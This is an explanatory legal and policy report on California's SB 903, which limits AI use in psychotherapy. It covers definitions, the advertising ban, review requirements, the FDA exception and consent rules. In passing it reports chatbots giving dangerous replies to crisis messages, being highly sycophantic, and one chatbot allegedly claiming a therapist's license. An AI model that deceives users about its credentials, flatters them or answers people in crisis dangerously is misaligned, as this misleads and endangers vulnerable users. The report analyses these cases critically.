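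Researchers also don't know how often chatbots harm people in everyday use. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review that Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others published in August. They found 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots built on language models and sorted the harms into 22 types. They concluded that it remains unclear how often problems such as bias, invented facts and excessive agreement with the user occur, and how these problems affect users.

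### How both sets of findings can be true

The crisis test results are consistent with those of the Therabot trial, because a chatbot can help most of its users and still endanger a few. The trial measured how patients felt on average, while the tests looked for unacceptable individual replies. Heinz's team also screened out people with most of the symptoms that Moore and colleagues set out to test.

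Trials of this size are also poor at detecting rare harms. If none of 106 people came to a particular kind of harm, the true risk could still be nearly 3 percent. A far smaller risk would matter for a product as popular as ChatGPT. Each week, 1.2 million people share suicidal thoughts with it, so if ChatGPT responded dangerously to one in a thousand of them, that would be 1,200 people each week.

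In the crisis tests, researchers chose messages for which a bad reply would be easy to recognize, and no patient received the replies. A model that fails on two of ten difficult messages won't necessarily fail in a fifth of ordinary conversations, and some of its failures might do no harm. Measuring how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, and how often those failures cause harm, would require following large numbers of real users, including people in crisis, whom trials tend to exclude for good reasons.

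### Whether clinicians catch AI errors

SB 903 relied on licensed professionals to review what AI does in treatment, so their ability to spot its mistakes matters. In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, according to the National Elf Service. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff read more than 27,000 replies and corrected about one in 2,000.

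The rarity of these mistakes is encouraging for Therabot, but it also suggests that reviewing replies can be tedious, since it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. Participants had also already seen the faulty replies by the time anyone corrected them, and a count of corrections does not include errors the staff missed.

In the Swedish trial, a licensed psychologist checked every AI draft before the patient saw it, which is closer to what people usually mean by approval. The psychologist changed none of them. Either no draft needed changing, or the psychologist missed or tolerated some flaws. The first is somewhat more likely, because participants who received AI feedback did not report significantly more negative effects than those who received human feedback. But the researchers had excluded people at significant risk of suicide, so the psychologist probably saw few drafts about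 the kind of crisis in which other models had failed.

In a study by Moore and colleagues, a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist judged 100 of GPT-4o's replies to check the study's scoring, and the two agreed almost perfectly. People can evidently recognize a bad reply when they have a specific question to answer, such as whether it names any bridges. But a clinician reviewing a treatment plan or a long conversation usually has no such question and must notice the problem unprompted.

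AI errors may also be hard to notice. Kuta and colleagues cite a study in which therapists tried to tell transcripts of AI conversations from those of human therapists and were right 53.9 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Therapists who can't recognize a machine's style may still recognize bad advice, but reviewers can't rely on an odd style to alert them to mistakes.

To test clinician review directly, researchers could plant known errors in AI drafts and count how many the clinicians catch, preferably at their normal working pace. Neither the Therabot trial nor the Swedish one did this, so they cannot show how much SB 903's review requirement would have protected patients.

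## Which services and products the bill covered, and its ban on advertising chatbots as therapy

SB 903's advertising ban would have restricted what people and companies claim about companion chatbots. The bill would not have stopped people from confiding in ChatGPT or required OpenAI to turn them away. The scope of the ban and the bill's other rules depended on a few definitions, the most important of which came from a 2025 law.

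### What counted as psychotherapy

SB 903 defined psychotherapy services as services provided to diagnose or treat a person's mental health or substance use disorder. The definition did not mention techniques or settings, so whether a service counted depended on its purpose. Talking with a friend about a bad week would not count, nor would a class on coping with exams, unless someone offered it as treatment for a disorder.

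The rules on reviewing and recording used another term, psychotherapeutic communication. The enrolled text that GovBuddy reproduces defines this as a spoken, written or nonverbal interaction "in a clinical or professional setting" meant to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder "or concern." Examples include suggesting therapeutic strategies and working with a patient on treatment goals.

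"Psychotherapeutic communication" is broader than "psychotherapy services" because it includes conversations about concerns that aren't diagnosable disorders. A counselor's conversation with someone who is worried about their drinking could qualify, for example. But the term is also narrower, because the conversation must take place in a clinical or professional setting, a phrase the bill left undefined. A therapist's video session with a patient at home presumably qualifies, while a chat with ChatGPT at home presumably does not. It is unclear whether an app that a clinic recommends and the patient uses alone at home would qualify.

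The advertising ban used only the term "psychotherapy services," which has no such limit. Home use would not have exempted a company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression.

### What the bill excluded

General wellness education and guidance did not count as psychotherapeutic communication if it aimed at overall well-being rather than treatment of a specific disorder or concern. A talk about sleep habits would be one example. This exclusion did not apply directly to the advertising ban, because the ban did not use the term "psychotherapeutic communication." That probably made little difference, since a wellness class that treats no disorder is not a psychotherapy service.

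Section 4989.87 exempted five things from the whole bill: self-help and educational materials, AI for training or simulation, certain research, religious counseling, and peer support.

To qualify for the exemption, self-help materials had to be available to the public and could not purport to offer psychotherapy services. Books and videos clearly fit. An interactive chatbot that leads users through a workbook might also fit, but the bill did not define "materials." The question hardly matters for the advertising ban, because the exemption covered only products that did not purport to offer psychotherapy, and those would comply with the ban anyway. The exemption could have mattered much more to a company trying to avoid the review requirement.

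The training exemption would presumably have covered a simulated patient that students use to practice interviewing. It would have applied only to AI used "solely" for training or simulation, so a program that also treated real patients would not have qualified.

The bill exempted research only if an academic or nonprofit institution conducted it and followed recognized rules on privacy or the protection of human subjects. A Dartmouth team's Therabot trial seems like the kind of study the exemption would have covered. A company's test of a chatbot on its own customers would not have qualified unless a university or nonprofit conducted it.

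The bill defined religious counseling and peer support as services that people provide. Religious counseling had to come from clergy, pastoral counselors or other religious leaders acting within their religious duties. It also had to be explicitly faith-based and could not be presented as psychotherapy. Peer support had to come from "individuals with lived experience" of a mental health condition or of recovery from a substance use disorder, and could not include clinical intervention.

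A chatbot probably could not have used either exclusion, because it is neither a member of the clergy nor a person who has recovered from an addiction, even if it was trained on sermons or recovery stories. The bill's rules also applied to "an individual, corporation, or entity," which suggests that the drafters used "individual" to mean a human being. A pastor who used AI to help draft replies would have had a better case, because the pastor would still have been doing the counseling.

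A chatbot outside these exclusions could still have complied with the bill. For example, the maker of a prayer chatbot would have complied with the advertising ban without an exclusion if nobody claimed that the chatbot treated a disorder. The company would have risked violating the ban if it advertised "faith-based therapy for depression" and the product met the definition of a companion chatbot.

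### Which chatbots are companion chatbots

Earlier versions of SB 903 used the term "companion chatbot" without defining it. In July, legislators adopted the definition in Section 22601 of the Business and Professions Code. That definition comes from SB 243, the 2025 law that requires suicide-prevention protocols for companion chatbots.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* reproduces that definition, which requires a system to communicate in ordinary language, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs," for example by showing human-like features and being able to maintain a relationship.

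The definition has three exceptions:

- Bots that serve only business or practical purposes, such as customer service, a company's internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis of source information.
- Video game bots that can talk only about the game. A bot that can discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct does not qualify.
- Stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship with the user and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

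The definition of a companion chatbot has no exception for health care products, so a therapy chatbot can qualify if it meets the other criteria.

Lawyers and legislative staff have disagreed about whether general-purpose chatbots meet the definition. The law firm Perkins Coie describes companion chatbots as a narrower category, "designed to engage users in ways that can meet social or emotional needs." Another firm, ZwillGen, thinks the definition "presumably aims to capture most general-purpose LLMs" (large language models) and notes that it does not depend on a system's purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether their products are covered, especially general-purpose ones.

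The staff analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) contrasts ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with products that companies market as companions. But it quotes TechNet and other trade groups, which objected that the definition still included general-purpose models. The groups asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a social need, and whether remembering earlier questions counts as sustaining a relationship.

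By July 2026, staff had adopted the broader reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots." Staff reasoned that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, remember past chats and can be highly sycophantic.

The broader reading fits the wording better, because the definition depends on what a system is capable of and doesn't contain the word "designed," on which the narrower reading relies. The exception for productivity tools probably doesn't exempt ChatGPT, because it covers only bots with no other use. Legislators later reused the definition unchanged in SB 1119, the child-safety law that Newsom signed in September. Staff had already told one committee about the broader reading, so the reuse is weak evidence that legislators accepted it.

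Scripted therapy chatbots are harder to classify. Woebot, whose consumer app served about 1.5 million people before it closed in 2025, used prewritten replies, according to Assembly staff. A company could argue that such a program is not "adaptive" or cannot meet anyone's social needs. If that argument succeeded, SB 903 would have let the company call a scripted program a therapist while banning that claim for a more sophisticated one. Other laws might still have applied.

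### What the advertising ban prohibited

Section 4989.84(a) would have barred people, companies and other organizations from advertising or "otherwise purporting to offer" psychotherapy services delivered through a companion chatbot. The ban expressly covered claims that the chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy.

Regulators described this ban differently. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version, summarizes it at one point as a rule that nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, but the enrolled ban does not include the word "provide." The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) came closer to the enrolled text in August, describing a ban on advertising or purporting to offer these services.

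Because of the missing word, a company that let a chatbot treat people without advertising or claiming to offer therapy would not have violated the ban. It might still have violated the bill's review requirement or existing licensing laws. The Medical Board holds that AI may not practice medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients.

The phrase "otherwise purporting to offer" covers more than paid advertisements. It could include a website tagline, an app store description or a product's name. The bill's co-sponsors gave legislators a list of "AI Therapists" that included TherapistGPT and Abby-Your AI Therapist. Those names alone present the products as therapists, so if the products are companion chatbots, the bill would have required their makers to rename them.

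An advertising claim could have violated the ban even if it was true. The ban applied when a companion chatbot provides the services, so a company could not have defended itself by proving that its chatbot treats depression. The wording gives some support to the opposite defense, that the chatbot provides no real psychotherapy and so there were no services to advertise. But that reading would have exempted the most misleading products, and it is hard to reconcile with the express mention of claims that a chatbot is a therapist.

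Many companies could probably have complied by rewriting their marketing without changing the chatbot. Changing "AI therapist" to "wellness companion" might have been enough. Avoiding the word "therapy" would not always have been enough, since a company that says its chatbot treats depression is still claiming to treat a disorder. "Helps with anxiety" is harder to classify, because anxiety is both an ordinary feeling and part of the name of several disorders. The bill had no test for such phrases, although the licensing boards could have adopted rules to clarify them.

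### How the rules would have applied to five products

The ban would have been easiest to apply to a character bot named "Psychologist". Character.AI's bots appear to fit the definition of a companion chatbot, and Assembly staff wrote in their analysis of SB 1119 that Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are explicitly marketed as having personas for needs that include therapy. Psychologists need a license to use that title, so a licensing board could reasonably have treated the name as a claim that the bot is a therapist. The ban had no exception for disclaimers, though the company could have argued that nobody was really offering treatment if a disclaimer said the character was fictional.

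It is less clear who would have been liable. If a user created and named the character, both that user and the company that displayed it might have purported to offer therapy. Liability is even less clear for claims that a model makes up during a conversation, such as the therapist's license that a chatbot allegedly claimed in Sewell Setzer's case. A chatbot is not an individual or a corporation, so a board would have had to treat its words as the company's. AB 489, the 2025 law on AI and health care titles, is clearer on this point because it covers an AI product's "functionality" as well as its advertising.

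The ban would not have applied to a meditation app with recorded exercises and no chatbot. Recordings that help people relax are also a good example of wellness guidance or self-help material. Some meditation apps now include chatbots, such as Headspace's Ebb, which Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) describes as a mental health chatbot. If Ebb is a companion chatbot, whether the ban applied would have depended on what Headspace claimed about it. Headspace could probably have invited users to reflect on a stressful day with Ebb, but it could not have promised that Ebb would treat their anxiety disorder. A company that also employed human therapists could still have advertised their services as therapy, as long as it did not suggest that the chatbot provided them.

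The ban would have applied to advertising aimed at health plans as well as consumers. If a chatbot maker's sales brochure offered "AI therapy" for a plan's members, the maker could have been in violation, and so could the plan if it repeated the phrase in a letter to them. The plan might have tried to rely on the exception for bots that serve only a business's operational purposes. That exception could have covered a bot that only answers questions about coverage, but it would have been hard to apply to a product that treats patients.

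The sale could also have made the bill's other rules more relevant. A health plan that gives members a chatbot for their depression looks much more like an organization that "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy than a company with an app in an app store does. If only members could use the chatbot, it would not be "available to the public," so the self-help exemption would not apply. The bill left open whether a member who used it at home would be in a clinical or professional setting.

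Clinician supervision might not have exempted a companion chatbot from the advertising ban. The ban had no exception for chatbots whose replies a licensed professional had reviewed and approved, and it covered services provided "through the use of" companion chatbots, which could easily include a clinician's use of one as a tool. A clinic could have argued that its clinician provided the therapy and the chatbot was only a tool. That argument is close to how Senator Steve Padilla described the bill's purpose in his office's announcement of final passage, where he said AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself."

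SB 903 would have let a chatbot talk to patients without a professional's review if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. But the advertising ban had no exception for FDA-cleared products. If such a product was also a companion chatbot, its maker could have supplied it to patients but not advertised it as psychotherapy. Even an accurate statement that the FDA had cleared it to treat depression might have violated the ban.

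This may have been an accident. The June version exempted FDA-cleared tools from the entire bill when people used them for their approved purpose. Assembly staff recommended deleting that exemption because it made the narrower one, for chatbots that communicate directly with patients, redundant. They did not mention advertising in their explanation. Legislators could have handled the issue differently, as SB 1119 shows. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), that law requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, but exempts chatbots designed for that purpose and regulated by the FDA as medical devices.

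The maker of an FDA-cleared chatbot could still have argued that its product was not a companion chatbot. That argument would have had a decent chance if the product delivered a fixed course of exercises and remembered nothing about the user, but not if it chatted warmly and asked about things the user had mentioned the week before, even though those features might be part of what makes the treatment work.

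In the remaining case, which is the most common, someone asks ChatGPT why their heart suddenly races and whether these are panic attacks, and ChatGPT explains what a panic attack is and suggests slow breathing. Even if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, answering a question is not advertising therapy. The ban would have affected OpenAI only if it, or someone else, had promoted ChatGPT as a therapist or as a treatment for a disorder.

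The review requirement probably would not have applied to this exchange either. It covered AI used in connection with psychotherapy services, triage or screening. OpenAI does not provide ChatGPT to treat panic disorder, and here the chatbot gave general information to a user outside a clinical setting.

The doubt grows as the conversation becomes more like treatment. If a user describes their symptoms for an hour, and ChatGPT concludes that they probably have panic disorder and sets out six weeks of exercises, that looks a lot like diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI could reply that it provides a general-purpose tool, and that using it as a therapist does not make it a psychotherapy service. The definition favors OpenAI because it refers to services "provided to" diagnose or treat, which suggests that the test is the provider's purpose. But the bill did not expressly settle the point.

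OpenAI's position is weaker on triage. The bill defined triage as assessing a person's concerns and symptoms to determine how urgently they need psychotherapy, or what kind or level they need, and the definition did not require a clinical setting. Read literally, it could cover a general-purpose chatbot that tells a user their symptoms are mild enough to wait. The bill would have let AI recommend talking to a licensed professional, without anyone's prior approval, whenever someone expressed serious mental health concerns. It did not clearly protect a chatbot that also said how soon to do so.

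## What a licensed professional would have had to review

SB 903's review requirement would have mattered most to clinics and companies that use AI to treat patients. Section 4989.83(a) set a general limit on what AI could do for them, and Section 4989.84(b) listed five acts that AI could perform only with "review and approval by a licensed professional."

### The general limit

Anyone who provided or facilitated psychotherapy services could have used AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and neither could have involved psychotherapeutic communication. Administrative support means tasks like scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. The enrolled text on GovBuddy gives four examples of supplementary support: keeping records and notes, analyzing data to track a patient's progress, finding outside resources or referrals, and helping with documentation and workflow.

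The limit restricting AI to support begins with the words "Except as otherwise provided in Section 4989.84," which would have let AI do more if a professional approved. In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed wording without that phrase, so one section would have restricted AI to support while the next implied that AI could draft a diagnosis.

Staff had proposed the general limit to close a loophole. The June version defined "use of artificial intelligence" as support tasks and restricted only that use. Staff pointed out that this implied a company could hand psychotherapy over entirely to AI without breaking the rule.

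A professional would have had to review only one of the four kinds of supplementary support, the analysis of patient data. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) notes that the bill did not require anyone to review AI-written therapy notes, although the board had suggested considering such a requirement. The omission matters less than it seems to, because progress notes often contain an assessment and a plan, and a professional would have had to approve any diagnosis the software generated. That would include a diagnosis inferred from the transcript, but not one the therapist had stated and the software merely recorded.

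### The five restricted acts

The June version banned most of the five acts outright. AI could not make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or perform triage, and it could talk to patients in therapy only with FDA approval. A professional's review mattered only for recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses and treatment plans. The July amendments made the bill much more permissive by extending the qualifier "without review and approval" to all five acts. Some descriptions still reflect the earlier version, including the summary just above the enrolled text on GovBuddy's page, which says that professionals could not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions.

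The bill did not define **"making therapeutic decisions"**, but ending treatment or cutting sessions from weekly to monthly would presumably count. Legislators removed the word "independent" in July, so a clinic could not have argued that its software's decisions needed no approval because they followed the clinic's own protocol.

**Talking with patients.** AI would not have been allowed to "directly interact" with patients in any psychotherapeutic communication without approval, unless the FDA exception applied. This rule would have affected therapy chatbots in clinics.

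**Generating recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans.** The sensible reading of this rule is that AI could write a draft, but nobody could act on it or give it to the patient until a professional had approved it. The Swedish trial of AI-written homework feedback worked this way. Taken literally, the rule is impossible to follow, because nobody can review a treatment plan that AI has not yet generated.

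**Detecting emotions or mental states.** This could cover a lot of software. Kintsugi, whose chief executive spoke at an FDA meeting in November 2025, was developing a tool that screens for depression and anxiety from the sound of a person's voice in routine conversation. Software that scans patients' messages for suicide risk might also count. The Medical Board of California quoted an article that called such "risk-flagging" functions a gray area under the Illinois law on which SB 903 was modeled. Like that law, SB 903 did not mention them, but deciding that someone may be suicidal looks a lot like detecting a mental state.

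AI could not have **performed triage or screening** on its own. The state's hospital and medical associations complained that the June version would restrict tools that "help direct patients to the right care at the right time." After the July amendments, a clinic could have kept such a tool if a professional approved its decisions, but patients might have had to wait for that approval.

### The exception for FDA-cleared chatbots

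A tool could have talked with patients without a professional's review only if the FDA had approved or cleared it "for that use" and it complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A chatbot cleared to treat insomnia would not have qualified to treat depression.

As of late 2026, no chatbot meets the first condition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in its November 20 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation for accelerated review, but the designation does not guarantee authorization. If Newsom had signed the bill, the exception probably would not have applied to any chatbot when the law took effect in January.

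The FDA has authorized other mental health software. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker on the website of an app company, lists several digital treatments that doctors prescribe:

- EndeavorRx, a video game for children with ADHD, authorized in 2020
- reSET, for substance use disorder
- Somryst, for chronic insomnia
- NightWare, for nightmares
- Motivista, cleared on July 30, 2026, for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lack of motivation, alongside a clinician's care

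None of them uses generative AI. A program that only delivers fixed lessons might not meet the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, and if so, it would not have needed the exception.

The FDA has also authorized aids for diagnosing autism and assessing ADHD. Moen's *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026) counts six autism aids on the agency's list of AI devices. The exception would not have applied to these products, because it covered only direct communication with patients. If autism counted as a mental health disorder under the bill, a professional would have had to approve the result. That would have changed little in practice, since diagnostic aids are already meant to inform a clinician's decision.

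The exception's narrowness would have caused more trouble for a therapy chatbot. Within a few minutes, a therapist might notice that a patient sounds hopeless, suggest an exercise and adjust the plan. A chatbot doing the same would be detecting an emotion and generating recommendations, and FDA clearance would not have exempted either from review. Yet the bill's definition of psychotherapeutic communication includes offering therapeutic strategies and modifying treatment plans with the patient. A court might have decided that the exception covered whatever a conversation with an FDA-cleared chatbot necessarily involves, since otherwise it would have had little effect.

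The words "approved or cleared" might also not have covered devices that went through the FDA's De Novo process. The FDA clears a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and approves high-risk devices after a more demanding review. Under De Novo, it "grants" requests for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. The first therapy chatbot could well take that route, as EndeavorRx did. The broader exemption in the June version covered tools that the FDA had "cleared, authorized, or approved," but the enrolled text omits "authorized." A licensing board would probably not have held the omission against a company, because De Novo review is generally more demanding than clearance.

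The HIPAA condition would have been easier to apply to clinics than to app companies. HIPAA covers most health care providers, health plans, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It often does not cover companies that sell apps directly to consumers. Those companies would probably have had to meet HIPAA's standards voluntarily to use the exception, although the bill did not say so.

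### What the FDA's advisers said about AI therapists

At a meeting on November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to discuss almost exactly the kind of product the exception was for. The hypothetical product was a chatbot, built on a language model, that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who is not in therapy. The patient uses it alone at home.

According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members thought a prescription therapy chatbot could give people earlier access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient before prescribing it and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested a button that would connect the patient to more help with one tap. They were more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate to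 severe depression.

The committee was much more worried about an over-the-counter version that would diagnose and treat depression by itself. The approved minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record its view in late 2025 that AI could not yet reliably rule out other conditions, assess severity or detect suicidal thoughts. For the prescription version, members wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and testing that started under a clinician's oversight.

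SB 903 set no such conditions for cleared chatbots. It left them to the FDA, which has not yet decided what it will require. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics. One idea in the FDA paper is to rank what a device does partly by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision.

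### What AI could do without prior review

Section 4989.84(e) exempted three uses from "prior review and approval." These exemptions were probably among the last changes to the bill. Neither the Medical Board of California nor the California Board of Behavioral Sciences mentioned them when summarizing the July version, and LegiScan lists only one later amendment, from August 21.

One of the three uses was recommending a licensed professional to someone who expressed serious mental health concerns. AI could also schedule appointments, send reminders and explain how to prepare for a visit, as long as none of this involved triage or psychotherapeutic communication.

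The bill would also have let AI give someone a standardized questionnaire, score the answers by the questionnaire's own rules, and send the answers and score to a professional. But AI could not have used the answers or the score to "assess, evaluate, advise, inform, or make any decision" about the person's condition, or about what kind of psychotherapy they needed and how urgently.

### An example: a score of 16 on the PHQ-9

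Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives new patients the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire used in several of the chatbot trials. Patients rate how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The ninth problem is thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

One patient's first eight answers score 2, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 15. The patient answers "several days" to the ninth question, which adds 1 for a total of 16. Scores from 15 to 19 are usually classified as moderately severe depression.

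The table shows what the chatbot could have done next, assuming that it is artificial intelligence under the bill and has no FDA clearance.

| Step | Could the chatbot do it alone? |
| --- | --- |
| Ask the nine questions and add up the score | Yes |
| Send the nine answers and the score to a clinician | Yes |
| Offer the next free appointment, whatever the score | Yes |
| Suggest talking to a licensed professional | Probably, if the ninth answer counts as expressing a serious concern |
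| Show a crisis line number because of the ninth answer | Unclear |
| Tell the patient that 16 means moderately severe depression | No |
| Move the patient ahead of others on the waiting list | No |
| Ask whether the patient has a plan for suicide | No |
| Recommend weekly therapy | No |

The individual answers matter because the total score does not show that the patient reported thoughts of self-harm. Without the ninth answer, the score would have been 15, still in the same range. The bill allowed the chatbot to send both the total and the individual answers, but it did not say how soon a clinician had to look at them. If the patient finished the questionnaire at 9 p.m. on a Friday and nobody opened it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the answer about self-harm would have gone unread for 60 hours.

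The bill's wording might have stopped the chatbot from helping in the meantime. The clearest exemption would have let it suggest talking to a licensed professional about psychotherapy. Telling someone to call the 988 crisis line or 911 is different advice, and many people who answer crisis lines are not licensed therapists. The questionnaire exemption also would not have let the chatbot use the answers to "advise" the patient about their condition.

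There are good arguments that the chatbot could have shown the crisis number anyway. The bill defined triage as assessing someone's need for psychotherapy, and an emergency referral is not psychotherapy. If the chatbot were a companion chatbot, SB 243 would already have required a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and a licensing board would have been unlikely to punish a clinic for following that protocol. But a cautious clinic's lawyer might still have advised switching off any feature that reacted to the ninth answer.

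The clinic could have avoided most of this doubt by showing the crisis number to every patient, because the chatbot would not have been using anyone's answers. It could also have sent each completed questionnaire immediately to an on-call clinician. A simple rule in ordinary software, such as showing the number whenever the ninth answer is above zero, might not have counted as artificial intelligence.

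Follow-up questions are harder to replace. An answer of "several days" could mean a passing wish not to wake up, or that the patient has chosen a method. Someone has to ask which, and the chatbot would have needed a professional's approval to do so. The bill could have delayed that conversation if no clinician was available, but it could also have prevented a chatbot from wrongly deciding that the patient was safe. The FDA's advisers considered this kind of assessment beyond what AI could do reliably, so involving a person in these questions was a reasonable requirement. The bill would have been safer if it had said expressly that AI could always refer someone to emergency help.

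### Approving a live conversation

The bill did not define "review and approval". This hardly matters for a treatment plan, which a clinician can read, correct and sign. A conversation is harder to review because each reply depends on what the patient has just said.

The strictest interpretation is that a professional would have had to approve every message before the patient saw it. The best evidence is that the bill exempts a list of uses from "prior" review and approval, which implies that other uses need it. Approval also usually comes before the thing approved. But the rule itself does not contain the word "prior," which legislators could easily have added.

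Approving every message might not take much of a clinician's time. At the Therabot trial's average of 260 messages per participant, a clinician who spent 30 seconds on each reply would need 130 minutes per patient, about a third as long as eight weekly 50-minute sessions. The larger problem is that the clinician would have to be available whenever the patient wanted to talk, or a patient who wrote at 2 a.m. might wait until morning for an answer.

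This interpretation would suit treatment by written message, where patients do not expect an immediate reply. California doctors can already treat patients this way. The Medical Board of California says the law does not require real-time interaction if the care meets the usual professional standard. The interpretation would also suit a therapist who reads AI suggestions on a screen during a session, because the therapist decides which to use. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences has received a complaint about a therapist using AI to guide a session. SB 903's review requirement would probably have allowed that practice, though other rules might have applied.

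A looser interpretation is that a professional could review the chatbot once, decide that it suited a particular patient, and approve its use from then on. This would have made chatbots much more practical, but it is hard to reconcile with the FDA exception, because companies would have had little reason to seek FDA clearance if one approval could cover months of conversation. The professional would also have been approving replies that did not exist yet, unless the chatbot was scripted and a clinician could read everything it might say beforehand.

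Scripted programs might therefore have been the easiest way for therapists to give patients something to use between sessions. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had asked legislators to consider expressly allowing apps that help patients practice cognitive behavioral therapy skills. Its staff did not think the July version of the bill did so, unless the apps counted as self-help materials.

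A third possibility is that a professional watches the conversation as it happens and steps in when necessary. Therabot's researchers did something like this. One of them, Nicholas Jacobson, told the FDA committee that they monitored all messages "in near real time." A company that sold Therabot with the same supervision might still have violated the bill, because patients saw the replies before anyone had checked them.

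The licensing boards could have settled the question by adopting rules. Until they did, a cautious clinic would probably have had a professional approve each message, or not used a chatbot for therapy.

The bill also said little about who had to do the reviewing. The June version required approval by "the" licensed professional, which suggests the one treating the patient. The enrolled text says "a" licensed professional, so a company could have hired reviewers who had never met the patients. The bill did not limit how many conversations one person could review at a time. One of the FDA's advisers asked how to stop companies from employing too few people for this work. Chase Chick, who runs an app that brings in licensed counselors when a conversation raises concerns, answered that regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users. SB 903 had no such requirement. It did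 make professionals responsible for using AI in a "clinically appropriate" way, a standard that someone approving hundreds of messages an hour would be unlikely to meet.

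## Patient consent and the privacy of therapy records

SB 903 would have required a patient's consent before AI recorded or transcribed a session, though it did not generally require anyone to review the progress notes that an AI scribe drafts. The consent rule, in Section 4989.83(b), applied to any person or organization and covered triage and screening as well as therapy. A health plan that used AI to transcribe its intake calls, for example, would have needed the caller's consent.

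### What therapists had to tell patients

SB 903 would have required the therapist, before recording, to tell the patient or the patient's legally authorized representative that AI would be involved and to explain the tool's specific purpose. The enrolled text on GovBuddy allows spoken or written notice.

A therapist could have given the required notice without naming the company behind the software or saying where the recording would go or how long the company would keep it. Consent also had to be "informed," so a licensing board might have expected more than the minimum notice, but the bill did not define the word.

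Several accounts describe the rule as stricter than it was. The January version required written notice and written consent, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but the April version allowed spoken consent. Padilla still promised "clear written disclosure" in a statement in the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences described a notice given "verbally and in writing," but the enrolled text has "or" instead of "and."

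Two of the co-sponsors, the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, told legislators that the bill would require patients' consent whenever a professional used AI for administrative or supplementary support. The bill's actual requirement was narrower. The board's staff had found the April version unclear on this point, but concluded in August that the consent rule applied only to recording and transcribing. A therapist could therefore have had a language model turn rough notes into a progress note without asking the patient, as long as this broke no confidentiality law. The rule also would not have required consent for AI-written messages to patients, though another California law already requires a disclaimer on some of them.

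The bill's consent section would have required a clinic to get a patient's consent only if it recorded or transcribed AI triage. The digest printed above the bill, a summary by the Legislature's lawyers, implies, however, that any AI triage would have needed consent. Screening chatbots normally keep a log of what patients type, so a clinic using one would have needed consent if saving that log counts as recording.

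### What counted as consent

The bill defined consent as a "clear, explicit affirmative act" that unambiguously expressed the patient's informed and voluntary agreement. Patients could give consent aloud or in writing and could revoke it, but it had to be documented in the record.

Under SB 903, a patient's silence would not have counted as consent. Nor would hovering over, muting, pausing or closing something on a screen, so a clinic could not have treated a closed pop-up window as agreement. Consent obtained through deception would also have been invalid, for example if a therapist had falsely said that the software only kept track of time.

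Accepting general terms of use would not have counted as consent if the document combined its description of AI with certain other information. In the April version, any unrelated information disqualified the document, but by June only information "unrelated to the privacy of medical information" did. The change would have let a clinic describe its AI scribe in the medical privacy form that new patients sign, but not in a general agreement that also covered fees and missed appointments. The clinic would not have needed a separate form, but many patients probably sign the privacy form without reading it.

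The California Board of Behavioral Sciences asked legislators to require written consent, arguing that it would prevent disputes and give the board an objective record if a patient complained. Legislators kept spoken consent, which is easier for patients who are on the phone or have trouble reading. The documentation rule addresses part of the board's concern, but a therapist's own note is weak evidence in a dispute over whether the patient agreed.

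### One patient, from notice to withdrawal

Suppose Rosa starts seeing a marriage and family therapist who uses an AI scribe. The therapist would have satisfied the bill by explaining at the first appointment that the software uses AI to record their sessions and draft the notes, getting Rosa's verbal consent, and noting it in her record before turning the scribe on.

The notice would have covered only the purpose the therapist mentioned. If the scribe also scored Rosa's mood from her voice, the therapist would have had to tell her, and a professional would have had to review the scores. It is less clear whether the therapist would have had to mention that the company uses recordings to improve its product, because that could count as either a purpose of the tool or a separate activity of the company.

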